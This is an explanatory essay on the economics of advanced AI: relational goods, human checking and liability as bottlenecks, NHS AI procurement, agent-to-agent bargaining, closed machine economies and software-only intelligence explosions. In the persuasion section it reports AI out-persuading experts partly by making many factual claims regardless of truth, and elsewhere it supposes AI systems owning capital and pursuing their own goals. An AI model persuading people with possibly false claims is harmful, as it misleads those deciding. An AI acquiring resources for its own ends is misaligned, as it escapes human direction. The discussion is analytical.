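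Trammell still thinks the preference for human providers will slow the fall in labour's share, though not reverse it, and grants that people may always prefer watching Lionel Messi to watching any machine, however much is spent on it. Trammell is also writing about the labour share in the very long run, after machines can do everything a person can. Imas's essay is about where spending and jobs go in rich countries as commodities become cheap, which Imas says is a different question. The difference matters less than Imas suggests. If new machine-made goods absorb the household's $72, spending does not move to human services, whatever happens to the labour share. The household's share for human services could even fall from 20% to 10% if it moved $10 of its $20 from human tutors to AI ones.

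### The decline of the artisans

Imas answers the historical objection by arguing that most artisans lost their living in the last two centuries because households were poor. A family that needed shirts and chairs bought machine-made ones because they met the need at a fraction of the price, and it had little left over for anything else. Imas expects spending to shift again once such goods are cheap enough and incomes high enough.

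This could be right, but Imas does not say how rich people have to be before the shift begins, so no amount of past growth can count against the claim. Americans are already rich enough to buy shirts easily. They have not gone back to tailors, though they do eat out more. The stronger part of Imas's reply is that performers are too narrow a test. Trammell's 1.1% covers arts, entertainment and recreation but leaves out schools, hospitals, nurseries and restaurants, where most of Imas's 50 million relational workers are.

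Neither set of numbers is conclusive, because they cover different situations. People have had good machine alternatives to live entertainment for a century, in records and films, and they spend far more on films than on live theatre. Nursing and teaching had no machine alternative until recently, so the size of those sectors may reflect what machines could not do rather than what buyers wanted. The entertainment figures are therefore more relevant to a world in which machines can do the work, and they support Trammell's view. But a recording still gives the listener a particular person's voice, so its success does not simply show buyers preferring machines to people.

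When Patel put the argument from new goods to Imas, Imas accepted its logic. If the variety of machine-made goods grows fast enough and the variety of human services does not, Imas said, labour's share goes to zero even though people can have all the relational goods they want. The remaining disagreement between Imas and Trammell is a factual one about how quickly people find new things to buy from machines.

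The number of transistors in the world has risen at least a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, according to a result by the economist Chad Jones that Patel described. For decades, chips got cheaper faster than people found new uses for them, which is the pattern Imas's argument depends on. That may have changed recently. Patel noted that an H100, an AI chip from Nvidia, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although newer chips are better and there are many more of them. Imas took this as a case of new uses growing faster than supply, and called the number of new uses for compute the "ultimate question". The price of one chip is a rough guide, though, since AI companies that rent chips to train models are investing and may not yet have found customers for the results.

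Tutoring, therapy and routine medical advice should give more direct evidence, because AI now competes with people in all three. Economists could track what households at different incomes pay for human tutors as AI tutors become cheap and good. For Imas's argument to hold, the extra that families pay for a human must take up a growing share of their budget as they get richer, and keep doing so as new AI services appear. Surveys that compare rich and poor families in a single year cannot show this, because both groups choose from the same goods. Economists would have to follow the same services for many years, but each willingness-to-pay experiment so far took place at one moment.

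## Trust, permission and negotiation between people

Even if buyers came to prefer machines for every service, companies would still need people to sign contracts, grant permits and accept the blame if a product fails. These steps take time whatever a company sells, so they could slow economic change even if they employed few people and accounted for little spending.

### Why approvals could set the pace

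The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using markets is costly. People have to find prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that others keep them, and economists call the expense transaction costs. AI can do much of this work cheaply. The argument for slow change is that someone with the authority to decide, who will have to answer for the decision, must still make it.

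Suppose a hospital's safety officer can review ten proposals a week, and AI lets staff and suppliers prepare a hundred. Ten still go ahead, and the queue grows by ninety a week. If AI summaries also cut the time for each review to a fifth, fifty go ahead. The number that go ahead depends on how long each decision takes and how many decisions need an officer, however quickly people can write proposals.

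Employers already face something similar. AI has made it so cheap to write a tailored job application that some receive floods of them, which makes screening more expensive and good candidates harder to find, according to Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*

### Cheap work and scarce checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this into a model. For each task they compare the cost of having AI do the work with the cost of having a person check it:

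cost to automate = *H* / (*K* × (*A* + *P*))

cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

*H* is the amount of information the task involves, *K* is compute, *A* is public knowledge and *P* is the company's private data. In the second formula, *w* is the expert's wage, *S* is the expert's experience, and *t* is how long it takes to learn from the result whether the work was right. That may be milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for an investment in a start-up.

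Compute appears only in the first formula, so ten times as much compute cuts the cost of doing the work by 90% and leaves the cost of checking unchanged. Hiring better experts may not help, because they check faster but charge more. An expert with twice the experience checks in half the time, but at three times the wage, each check costs 50% more.

In the model, AI output is reliably useful only where AI is cheaper than a worker and people can afford to check the output. Suppose an economy has ten equal tasks, and people can afford to check four of them. If AI is cheaper than workers at three of those four, the useful share is 30%. If AI becomes cheaper at nine of the ten tasks, including all four that people can check, the share rises to its maximum of 40%. The other five tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

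Liability is also scarce, because whoever stands behind a piece of work could be held responsible for faults that appear later. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect profits to move towards companies that can insure results. They also expect there to be fewer people who can check work, because AI takes over the routine tasks that give junior staff experience, and the corrections senior staff make become training data for their replacements.

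The formulas are assumed rather than estimated, and the main result follows from leaving compute out of the second one. Catalini and colleagues defend this omission by arguing that AI systems checking other AI systems will share their blind spots and create false confidence. That is a good objection to having a model review its own work, but a weaker one where a test doesn't rely on an AI's judgement, such as loading a bridge to see whether it holds. Catalini and colleagues accept that better monitoring tools and simulated practice could increase people's capacity to check.

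Their model also only partly supports the view that change will be slow. When work is cheap but checking it is expensive, a company can profit by using AI without checking its output and leaving others to bear the harm. The shortage of checking then reduces the value of what companies produce, but it slows them down only if something requires them to check.

### A hospital buys a diagnostic system

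In July 2023 NHS England, which runs England's public health service, launched a £21 million programme to bring AI for chest scans to 66 hospital trusts, which would buy it through regional networks. It expected contracts by November and the first use on patients in December. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) followed three of the networks closely in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. These signed contracts in March, May and September 2024, and their hospitals began using the tools between two and nine months later. By June 2025, 43 of the 66 trusts were using them.

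A purchase began with a panel of radiologists, IT specialists and others, who scored four to nine bids. Some panel members struggled with the volume of technical documents or doubted that they knew enough about AI to choose. Losing suppliers questioned the decisions, and some brought legal challenges. The networks had no authority to sign for their hospitals, so either one trust signed a contract that the others agreed to adopt or each trust signed its own.

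Engineers often had to connect the software separately to each trust's systems. Each trust also had its own safety and data protection forms, and many trusts would not accept another trust's forms. Some governance committees met rarely. At one trust, the clinical safety officer joined a project meeting to go through the hazards, and approval came sooner. Staff then needed training, but it did not answer senior doctors' question about who would be accountable if the AI missed a disease.

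| Step | What AI can shorten | What law or official rules fix | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying to bid | Preparing the evidence | Medical device, data protection and security standards | National officials |
| Choosing a tool | Reading and comparing bids | Criteria the panel must consider, such as equity | The panel |
| Signing | Drafting, and answering losing bidders | Losing bidders' right to challenge | Programme leaders and the trusts |
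| Connecting the software | Most of the coding and testing | Little | IT managers, for access |
| Safety and data approval | Filling in each trust's forms | Safety and data protection assessments | Each trust's committee |
| Daily use | Training staff and sorting urgent scans | A person reads the scan first and decides | Radiologists |

The suppliers already had products to sell, so inventing the technology accounted for almost none of the delay. National rules explain only part of it, because all 66 trusts bought under the same programme, yet 24 were using the tools by November 2024 and 23 were still not using them in June 2025. Ramsay and colleagues point to differences in organisation, such as whether a network had already standardised its IT and whether it had a dedicated project manager. AI could now do much of the paperwork and integration that overwhelmed these teams, but the hospital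 would still have to decide to hold committee meetings more often.

Even after the purchase, the tool can change the order in which radiologists work but cannot reduce the number of scans they read, because a rule requires them to assess each scan before looking at the AI's reading.

Later additions may go faster. *The VIBE-HI framework* reports that in March 2026 Epic, which sells records software to hospitals, announced a tool that lets hospital staff set up AI agents without writing code. A hospital that already has a contract with Epic may not need a new tender for each agent. But the paper also cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders, in which only 22% were confident that they could produce a complete record of their AI's actions within 30 days. This suggests that some hospitals will adopt AI faster than they can supervise it, which is the pattern Catalini and colleagues predict.

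### Agents that bargain with each other

Companies can also save human time by letting software negotiate with software. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried this with 69 of its employees in December 2025. An AI interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then advertised the items, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking anyone to approve them. The employees exchanged the goods, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

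People still consented, but only once and in advance. The interviews took less than 690 minutes in total, or under four minutes per deal. If people can approve a budget and a list of wishes instead of each transaction, the number of transactions can grow much faster than the time spent approving them. This is the most direct answer to the safety officer example, because the queue disappears when one approval covers a whole class of decisions.

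The agents' trading worked partly because the stakes were low. The items typically sold for about $12, the buyers and sellers were colleagues, and their employer ran the market. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, a mistake that matters little at that price but would be serious if the agent were buying a house. Anthropic also notes that the law does not yet provide a framework for agents that trade on people's behalf.

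*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of businesses such as restaurants. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as offering something better. Newer models may not do this, but a business would still want to check before letting an agent spend its money.

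Agents may also serve some people worse than others. Anthropic secretly gave some employees a weaker model in parallel test runs. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, yet people rated their deals as equally fair with either model. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) had people write instructions for buying and selling agents, and found that results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. Much of the variation depended on who had written the instructions.

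Using an AI agent to negotiate with people can lead to worse deals. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,234 people played a game in groups of three, where any two players could agree on how to split 12 points. Every player was human, but the researchers labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round, mostly because they got worse terms in the deals they joined. The gap was 14.8 pence a round when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, nearly as large as the 16.0 pence gap for an independent AI.

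A loss of that size would not stop people from using agents. Someone who would otherwise pay a negotiator a fifth of the gains, or have no time to negotiate at all, would still be better off using an agent. But the loss does give people a reason to negotiate important deals in person as long as the other party is human.

Cheaper bargaining also does not settle who is responsible for the result. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that a company may have to answer for an AI's output even when it bought the work from outside. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds that governance requirements and the cost of changing record systems can keep work inside a company even after agents make outside suppliers cheaper to use.

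### Persuading the people who decide

When a deal needs someone's consent, AI may be able to win it faster than a person could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the last experiment, participants exchanged messages with either an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

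The AI also changed people's views on policy more than champion debaters did, by 4.6 percentage points. It wrote an average of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had trained against it. It seems to have been more persuasive because it made more factual claims, whether or not they were true, and participants were poor at telling which claims were true.

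When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on a new decision to donate was no longer detectable. This fading matters little to a fundraiser who already has the money or a salesperson with a signed contract, but it matters more for a project that needs support for years, such as a new power line.

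AI persuasion also saves time for only one side. The donation chats took a median of ten minutes of the donor's time. An AI can hold thousands of conversations at once, but a planning officer or hospital director can't. Unlike people giving away part of a bonus, officials answer for the outcome and hear from opponents, who can use the same AI. Losing bidders in the English hospitals could have used it to send far more detailed objections. If officials learn that AI can make false claims as persuasive as true ones, they have good reason to take longer over each decision.

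### Whether competition will remove the slow steps

A common reply is that none of these delays can last, because a company that lets agents sign its contracts will undercut one that waits for a manager, and a country that approves AI doctors quickly will draw investment away from one that doesn't. The model by Catalini and colleagues supports part of this argument, since companies in it gain by skipping checks.

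Whether competition removes human checks on AI depends on who pays when things go wrong. Suppose that checking an AI's reading of a scan costs $10 and that, without the check, one scan in 1,000 leads to harm costing $50,000, an average of $50 per scan. If companies have to pay for the harm, they will keep the check, and a rival that drops it will lose money. If patients bear the cost, dropping the check saves a company $10 per scan, and competition pushes every company to drop it. If the AI later improves until only one scan in 10,000 causes such harm, the average falls to $5, and even a fully liable company would do better without the check. Liability therefore keeps human checks in place only until the AI is good enough, while a law that requires a person keeps them however good the AI becomes.

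Who pays when AI causes harm is a political choice. Shahidi and colleagues describe a continuing dispute over whether the person relying on an AI should be liable for negligence or its developer should pay regardless of fault. A 2024 EU directive extends product liability to software and its updates. By contrast, US federal officials proposed in December 2025 to stop requiring descriptive "model cards" for AI in certified health software, according to *The VIBE-HI framework*. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, make the general point that it is up to people to design the institutions governing AI agents. Legislators can remove requirements for human involvement as well as protect them, so these limits are less secure than physical ones such as a shortage of steel.

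Competition between countries will probably most affect products that cross borders easily, such as software and drug designs. It affects a local planning authority much less, because a town that wants a power line cannot get its permit from another country. Hospitals are in between, since few patients will travel abroad for a chest scan, but voters can see that another country has shorter waiting lists and demand the same at home.

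## Whether a machine economy needs human customers

Hospital committees and a taste for human company can hold machines back only in transactions that involve people. Patel raised with Imas and Trammell the possibility that most transactions eventually won't involve people. People pay each other for haircuts and concerts, but they also buy machine-made goods, so some of their money leaves the human part of the economy. Machines that build chips, factories and more machines buy from other machines and don't need human services. Patel called this a closed loop and asked whether the human part must therefore keep shrinking as a share of the economy, even if it keeps growing in size.

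### Following the money

In a hypothetical economy with $100 of output, workers provide human services without equipment and spend all they earn. Machines make everything else without workers. Spending on human services grows 5% a year, spending on machine-made consumer goods 10%, and spending on new machines 30%.

| Who pays for what | Now | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pay people for services | $50 | $81 | $133 |
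| People buy machine-made goods | $30 | $78 | $202 |
| Machine companies buy new machines | $20 | $276 | $3,801 |
| Total | $100 | $435 | $4,136 |
| Human services as a share of the total | 50% | 19% | 3% |

Workers' pay more than doubles while their share falls from half to almost nothing, as Patel expects. But people own the machine companies, so the loop is not really closed. All the money those companies take in belongs to their owners, who receive $4,003 a year by year 20. The figures in the table are consistent only if the owners reinvest 95% of that income, up from 40% at the start.

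In this economy the human share of output is

(1 − *s*) × *h* / (1 − *s* × *h*)

where *s* is the fraction of their income that owners reinvest and *h* is the fraction of consumer spending that goes to human services. At the start *s* is 40% and *h* is 62.5%, which gives 50%. If neither changes, the human share stays at half however large the economy becomes. If owners come to reinvest 95% while consumers' tastes stay the same, it falls to 8%. The dispute between Imas and Trammell about new goods concerns *h*. Patel's argument adds *s*, and it works only if owners keep reinvesting a larger part of what they earn.

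### The people in a machine's supply chain

Patel's argument also assumes that machines can build machines without paying anyone. They cannot do that yet, although figures for a single industry can make it look closer than it is. In American computer and electronics manufacturing, the cost of capital was 30.3% of the value of production in 2024, according to FRED's *Computer and Electronic Products* (2025). The rest paid for staff and for parts, energy and services from other companies, which have their own workers and owners.

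Economists find capital's share along the whole supply chain by tracing those purchases back. Suppose a computer sells for $100, and the maker pays $30 to owners of capital, $25 to its staff and $45 to suppliers. If the suppliers and their own suppliers pay $20 of that to capital and $25 to workers, capital receives $50 in all. That matches the real computer industry's share of about half, which Trammell told Patel is very stable. If the maker replaced its entire staff with machines at the same cost, workers elsewhere would still receive $25 of every $100.

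Trammell expects AI eventually to raise the capital share to 100% along the whole production chain for at least some goods. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, concludes that machines that can copy themselves would dramatically raise growth and lower the labour share.

People might still find work in such a chain if their labour were cheap enough. Patel doubts it, because companies would organise production around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Trammell agreed that a person doing the last tenth of a job could slow the rest of the work or lower its quality. Patel's assumption that machines pay no humans is therefore wrong about today's economy but reasonable for one with very capable robots.

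### What zero demand for human work would require

If machines replaced people as tractors replaced horses, demand for human work would almost disappear. Albrecht (2026) argues in *You are not a horse* that it would reach zero only if no dollar anyone spent paid for human work at any point in a product's supply chain, including designing it, shipping it or cleaning the building where machines assembled it.

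Total pay depends on how much people and companies spend, the fraction they spend on activities that use human labour, and labour's share of the cost of those activities. Albrecht supposes that AI takes over 85% of the economy, and that labour makes up at least 30% of the cost of the remaining 15%, such as surgery, elder care and live performance. Labour's share of the economy is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%. Albrecht adds that demand for workers can rise even as labour's share falls. If the share fell from 60% to 4.5%, the economy would have to grow about thirteenfold to keep total pay steady.

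The 4.5% depends on the 15%, which Albrecht assumes. Labour's share could also be smaller if owners reinvest heavily, because spending on new machines counts as final spending too. If 95% of all spending went on machines built without human labour, and consumers still spent 15% of the rest on human-intensive activities, labour's share would be 0.05 × 0.15 × 0.30, or about 0.2%. The economy would then have to grow about 270-fold to keep total pay where it was.

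Albrecht argues that automation need not drive workers out, noting that labour receives 67% of value added in the American industries that buy the most software and 55% in those that buy the least. But until recently, software mostly helped skilled staff do their jobs, so these figures are weak evidence about software that could do the jobs itself.

### Owners who never stop investing

Human owners could break the loop by spending their profits on other people. Whether they would depends on who the owners are. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that about a quarter of people in the United States have no net wealth and 42% own no shares. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in housing, which is of little use to robots.

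In the past, they argue, capital accumulation tended to correct itself. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich bought more equipment, the return on it fell and wages rose. Machines that need no workers would end that correction, and wealth would drift towards whoever saves most. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes and earn 20% a year, and one reinvests 90% of the income while the other reinvests 50%. After 30 years, the first holds 89% of their combined wealth. If the return were 5%, the first would hold 64%.

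A government could tax capital and share out the proceeds, but investors can put their new money in a country with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel estimate that the low-tax country would have twice as much of an investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return.

Even very rapid reinvestment need not make machines a larger share of the economy, because their price may fall. Trammell told Patel that if every robot could build 100 more in a year, the interest rate measured in robots would be about 10,000%. But if there were 100 times as many robots and each cost 99.5% less, their total value would have halved. This can't happen in standard growth models where a machine can always be traded for the same amount of consumption. The total value of machines keeps up with their number only if someone continues to want more of them.

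Patel asked whether a single greedy industrialist who always wanted more robots would be enough, and Trammell said yes. In Trammell's essay, two people competing to own more capital could in principle drive labour's share to zero, once machines can be built without human labour. Other owners might accumulate capital for reasons other than greed, such as spreading a religion, living much longer, or creating vast numbers of happy artificial minds.

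Imas replied that preferences don't usually work this way. Rich people tend to seek the admiration of others, and historically they have bought many things and built libraries. If returns on capital fell, they would also have less reason to invest and more to consume. Patel answered that fortunes have dispersed largely because their owners died and left them to heirs who managed them badly, which longer lives or stricter trusts could prevent. Imas had no answer to the argument that a few exceptions would be enough if they held most of the wealth. No one knows how many such owners there will be, but the example of the two savers shows why even a few could matter.

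AI systems might also become owners. Patel expects competition to favour the fastest-growing companies, including any run by AI, and those probably won't be the ones that spend most on human services. Imas sees no reason to think that an AI making decisions for its own welfare would prefer to deal with people. Imas suggests that people's preference for one another might last, because those who have it are more likely to find a mate and have children. That would sustain demand from human buyers, but it wouldn't stop AI owners from outgrowing them.

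### If the owners stop buying

Others worry that machine companies will run out of customers. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an island with 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The owners each want 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items although its machines could produce 10,000.

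Imas turns this into a model in which companies produce only what people will buy:

output = *b* / (1 − *m*)

Here *b* is what people would spend whatever their income, and *m* is the average share of each extra dollar of income that they spend. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. With a labour share of 60%, *m* is 0.62, and a *b* of 38 gives an output of 100. AI then cuts the labour share to 5% and prices by 30%. *m* falls to 0.235, while *b* rises only to 40 because people already have most of what they want, so output drops to 52.

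Imas thinks a collapse is unlikely, partly because the labour share would have to fall a long way first. How far depends on how much people buy when prices drop. With *b* at 40, output in the model shrinks once the labour share falls below 57%. If cheaper goods raised *b* by half, to 60, the labour share could fall to about 33% before output shrank.

This version depends most on the assumption that money the owners don't spend drops out of the economy, so Imas adds investment. Before AI, companies invest 15% of output. After AI, they would have to invest more than half to use up the owners' savings. If interest rates can't fall far enough to make that worthwhile, output drops to about 37.

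The closed loop would supply investment on that scale. In the table above, investment passes 60% of output by year 10. The two worries therefore make opposite assumptions about what owners do with their savings, since a machine economy that outgrows its human customers needs owners eager to invest, while a collapse needs owners who will neither spend nor invest. Patel found it absurd that a world with human-level AI would see no point in building more data centres. Trammell also thought the conditions for a collapse very implausible, and Imas replied that this was the point of the essay.

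Imas gives two further reasons for doubt. Governments would probably respond with social insurance or publicly owned investment funds before output shrank. In the Ghosts of Electricity essay, relational goods also give rich owners something else to spend on, because people's wish for what others can't have is hard to satisfy. These owners may therefore go on paying other people long after they have enough fish.

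The danger is harder to dismiss over a few years than over decades. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy in which workers spend more of their income within an industry than owners do, so each company that replaces workers reduces demand for all the others. If ten similar companies share a market, each saves the full wage of a worker it dismisses but bears only about a tenth of the lost sales. Each company can therefore gain by automating, even if they all end up worse off when they all do it.

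Owners also spend very little of the gain when their shares rise in value. In an illustrative calculation in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), each extra dollar of shareholders' AI gains adds about 1.6 cents to consumer demand. Some models show no slump because their assumptions prevent one. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) acknowledges that its economy always produces as much as it can, which rules out a recession caused by displaced workers spending less.

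So far, the labour share of income in the United States has fallen without mass unemployment. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, econjared quotes figures showing that real hourly wages have risen 3% since the end of 2019, while profits have risen 50%. But this shift from workers to owners is tiny compared with the one in Imas's example.

Trammell told Patel that there is only a narrow range in which AI could take many jobs without creating enough wealth to support the people who lost them. AI good enough to take many jobs should also make most goods much cheaper and raise the return on savings, so even small savings would go far. The argument is weaker for the many people who have no savings. Imas worries more about gradual job loss, as when American telephone operators lost their jobs to machines between 1920 and 1940 and mostly ended up in worse-paid work. Gradual losses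 might never cause the kind of emergency that makes governments act.

An economy can also shrink because people save too little. In *Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell and colleagues, young workers save part of their wages, and those savings pay for the next generation's equipment. Software that lasts longer reduces the need for new programmers, so wages and savings fall. In one simulation that Imas describes, national income rises 7.8% and then drops to 4.2% below where it started. When workers save much more of their pay, longer-lasting software leaves them permanently better off.

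### Whether the last buyer has to be a person

Some AI researchers think economists are wrong to assume that every supply chain must end with a human buyer. If future AI systems wanted films and cars, they would be customers like anyone else. If they wanted to cure diseases or build rockets instead, they would still buy steel and electricity. Jeff Bezos already spends heavily on rockets, and they argue that the economy would not collapse if everyone did the same.

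Economists reply that their models don't need a human buyer at every step. A company that buys a robot to build more robots is investing, and investment counts as demand. In the simplest model in Trammell's essay, machines multiply without human labour, and people matter only as consumers. But investors buy machines because they expect something from them later. If every large company put all its money into rockets that no one expected to pay off, share prices would collapse, because shareholders want a return. As Trammell and Patel put it, "every dollar invested will eventually be consumed". The machine economy can manage without human shoppers, but it needs an owner who wants what it will eventually produce. The critics are right about an AI that controls its own money and pursues its own goals, because the AI itself is then that owner.

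GDP would be a poor guide to an economy of that kind. Most of what AI produces today counts as an input to other goods, so it does not appear separately in the total. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, propose an additional set of accounts that treats AI as a separate economy trading with the human one. The electricity and computing power that AI systems use would count as imports, and training a new model would count as investment. Trammell and Patel discussed an extreme case, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material of each solar system it reaches. Trammell thought that even with such machines the labour share could stay high "the way we usually count it", because the accounts might leave out most of their activity.

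The closest thing to a closed loop today is the computing power that companies use to develop better AI. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI compute rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. Reliable data on its use are scarce, so they assume that about half goes to training and research and half to running models for users. Investors are paying for training and research largely because they expect running models for users to bring in far more money later. Nearly all of today's paying users are people or companies that sell to people.

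## Whether AI software can keep speeding up its own improvement

Whether research on AI software could keep speeding up without new chips or staff depends on how much each improvement helps researchers find the next one.

### The loop and its condition

Cunningham and colleagues measure progress in algorithms by efficiency. An algorithm is twice as efficient as another if it needs half the compute to train an equally capable model. A gain in efficiency affects later research directly, by giving researchers more to build on but leaving them fewer easy ideas to find. It also makes AI models more capable, and more capable models help to find the next gain.

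With human researchers and compute fixed, progress keeps speeding up if

*d* + *c* × *h* > 1

Here *d*, the direct effect, is the percentage change in researchers' yearly addition to efficiency when efficiency is 1% higher and AI gives no extra help. *c* is the percentage rise in capability from 1% more efficiency, and *h* is the percentage rise in the yearly addition from 1% more capability.

The threshold is 1 because growth is a percentage. Suppose efficiency is 100 and researchers add 50 points a year, which is growth of 50%. When efficiency reaches 200, they have to add 100 points a year to keep growth at 50%. Each 1% rise in efficiency therefore has to raise the yearly addition by 1% to keep growth steady. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found *d* to be well below 1, so companies there have needed more and more research effort to maintain the same growth.

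For example, if *d* is 0.3, *c* is 2 and *h* is 0.2, the total is 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7, and progress slows. If *h* is 0.45 instead, the total is 1.2, and progress accelerates. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take if the first took a year.

| Doubling of efficiency | Total of 0.7 | Total of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 15 months | 10 months |
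| Fifth | 28 months | 7 months |
| Tenth | 78 months | 3 months |
| All ten together | 30 years | 6 years |

In the accelerating case, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many would fit into the first eight years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this could happen only if the time taken by each round of improvement shrank towards zero. Designing, training and testing a model always takes some time, so Ord expects the acceleration to end when companies can't make the rounds any shorter. If no doubling could take less than three months, the doublings would stop shortening at the eleventh, but efficiency would still rise 16-fold a year after that. Ord adds that progress can become faster than any constant growth rate without reaching infinity, provided each round brings a large enough gain.

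### Full automation is neither enough nor necessary

Research can slow down even if AI does all of it, although I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) includes a model in which AI can do everything a human researcher does, and doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Many of them may duplicate one another's work. If twice as many researchers find only 41% more, the elasticity is 0.5. Adding a direct effect of 0.3 gives 0.8, and each doubling of efficiency then takes 15% longer than the one before.

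AI may also speed up only part of the work. If training a model has two equally costly steps and AI makes only one of them cheaper, the total cost can fall by at most half. Progress then speeds up for a while and stalls, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect larger gains in work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, than in designing new architectures.

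AI doesn't have to take over every research task for progress to accelerate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) describes research in which some tasks always need a person, but their share shrinks as AI improves. Progress then accelerates only if AI improves quickly enough in two ways. It must become able to do more of the tasks, or the remaining human ones will hold up progress. It must also get more done per chip, or a company will have to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks.

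Tadepalli measures the first with data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR tracks the length of the tasks that the best models complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work left to people, so three doublings would leave them about 6% of that work. Tadepalli credits about half of this progress to software and the rest to growing compute.

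The threshold for each kind of progress is a return of 1, meaning that doubling the total research done so far must at least double the range of tasks or the work done per chip. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for work done per chip. The 1.07 comes from dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by research growth of 0.86 a year, both in logarithms, so a small error in either could push it below 1. Progress accelerated in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence, though Tadepalli warns against reading this share as a probability. It was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

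The data on task lengths come from software and research tasks that METR could set and score, and much of a researcher's job may be harder to test. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, and that need is the main objection to a software-only acceleration.

### How far compute limits research

An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method has to train a model to test the idea. If thinking and experiments are complements, a company with millions of AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips would soon have far more ideas than it could test.

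Whitfill and Wu show that whether the loop sustains itself depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. When this elasticity is above 1, labour can make up for missing compute, and the loop sustains itself if the direct effect plus the elasticity of progress to research effort exceeds 1. When it is below 1, even unlimited labour can raise research effort only to a ceiling. Progress can then keep accelerating only if the direct effect alone exceeds 1, in which case a fixed team of humans could have set off an explosion without AI.

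The ceiling may still be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates it with a standard formula in which labour and compute matter equally at the start. The table also gives the formula's result for a company with 1,000 times as much research labour as today.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed of progress with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
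|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |

Forethought, a research group that also published Eth and Davidson's report, was replying to Epoch AI. Epoch had cited an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7, and argued that a similar elasticity would end a software-only acceleration early.

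Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. If labs respond to cheaper compute by buying much more of it per employee, compute and employees are good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, far above 1.

They then assumed that what matters is the number of experiments a lab can run on models close in size to its largest. Chips got cheaper, but the largest models grew so much that each experiment became more expensive. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

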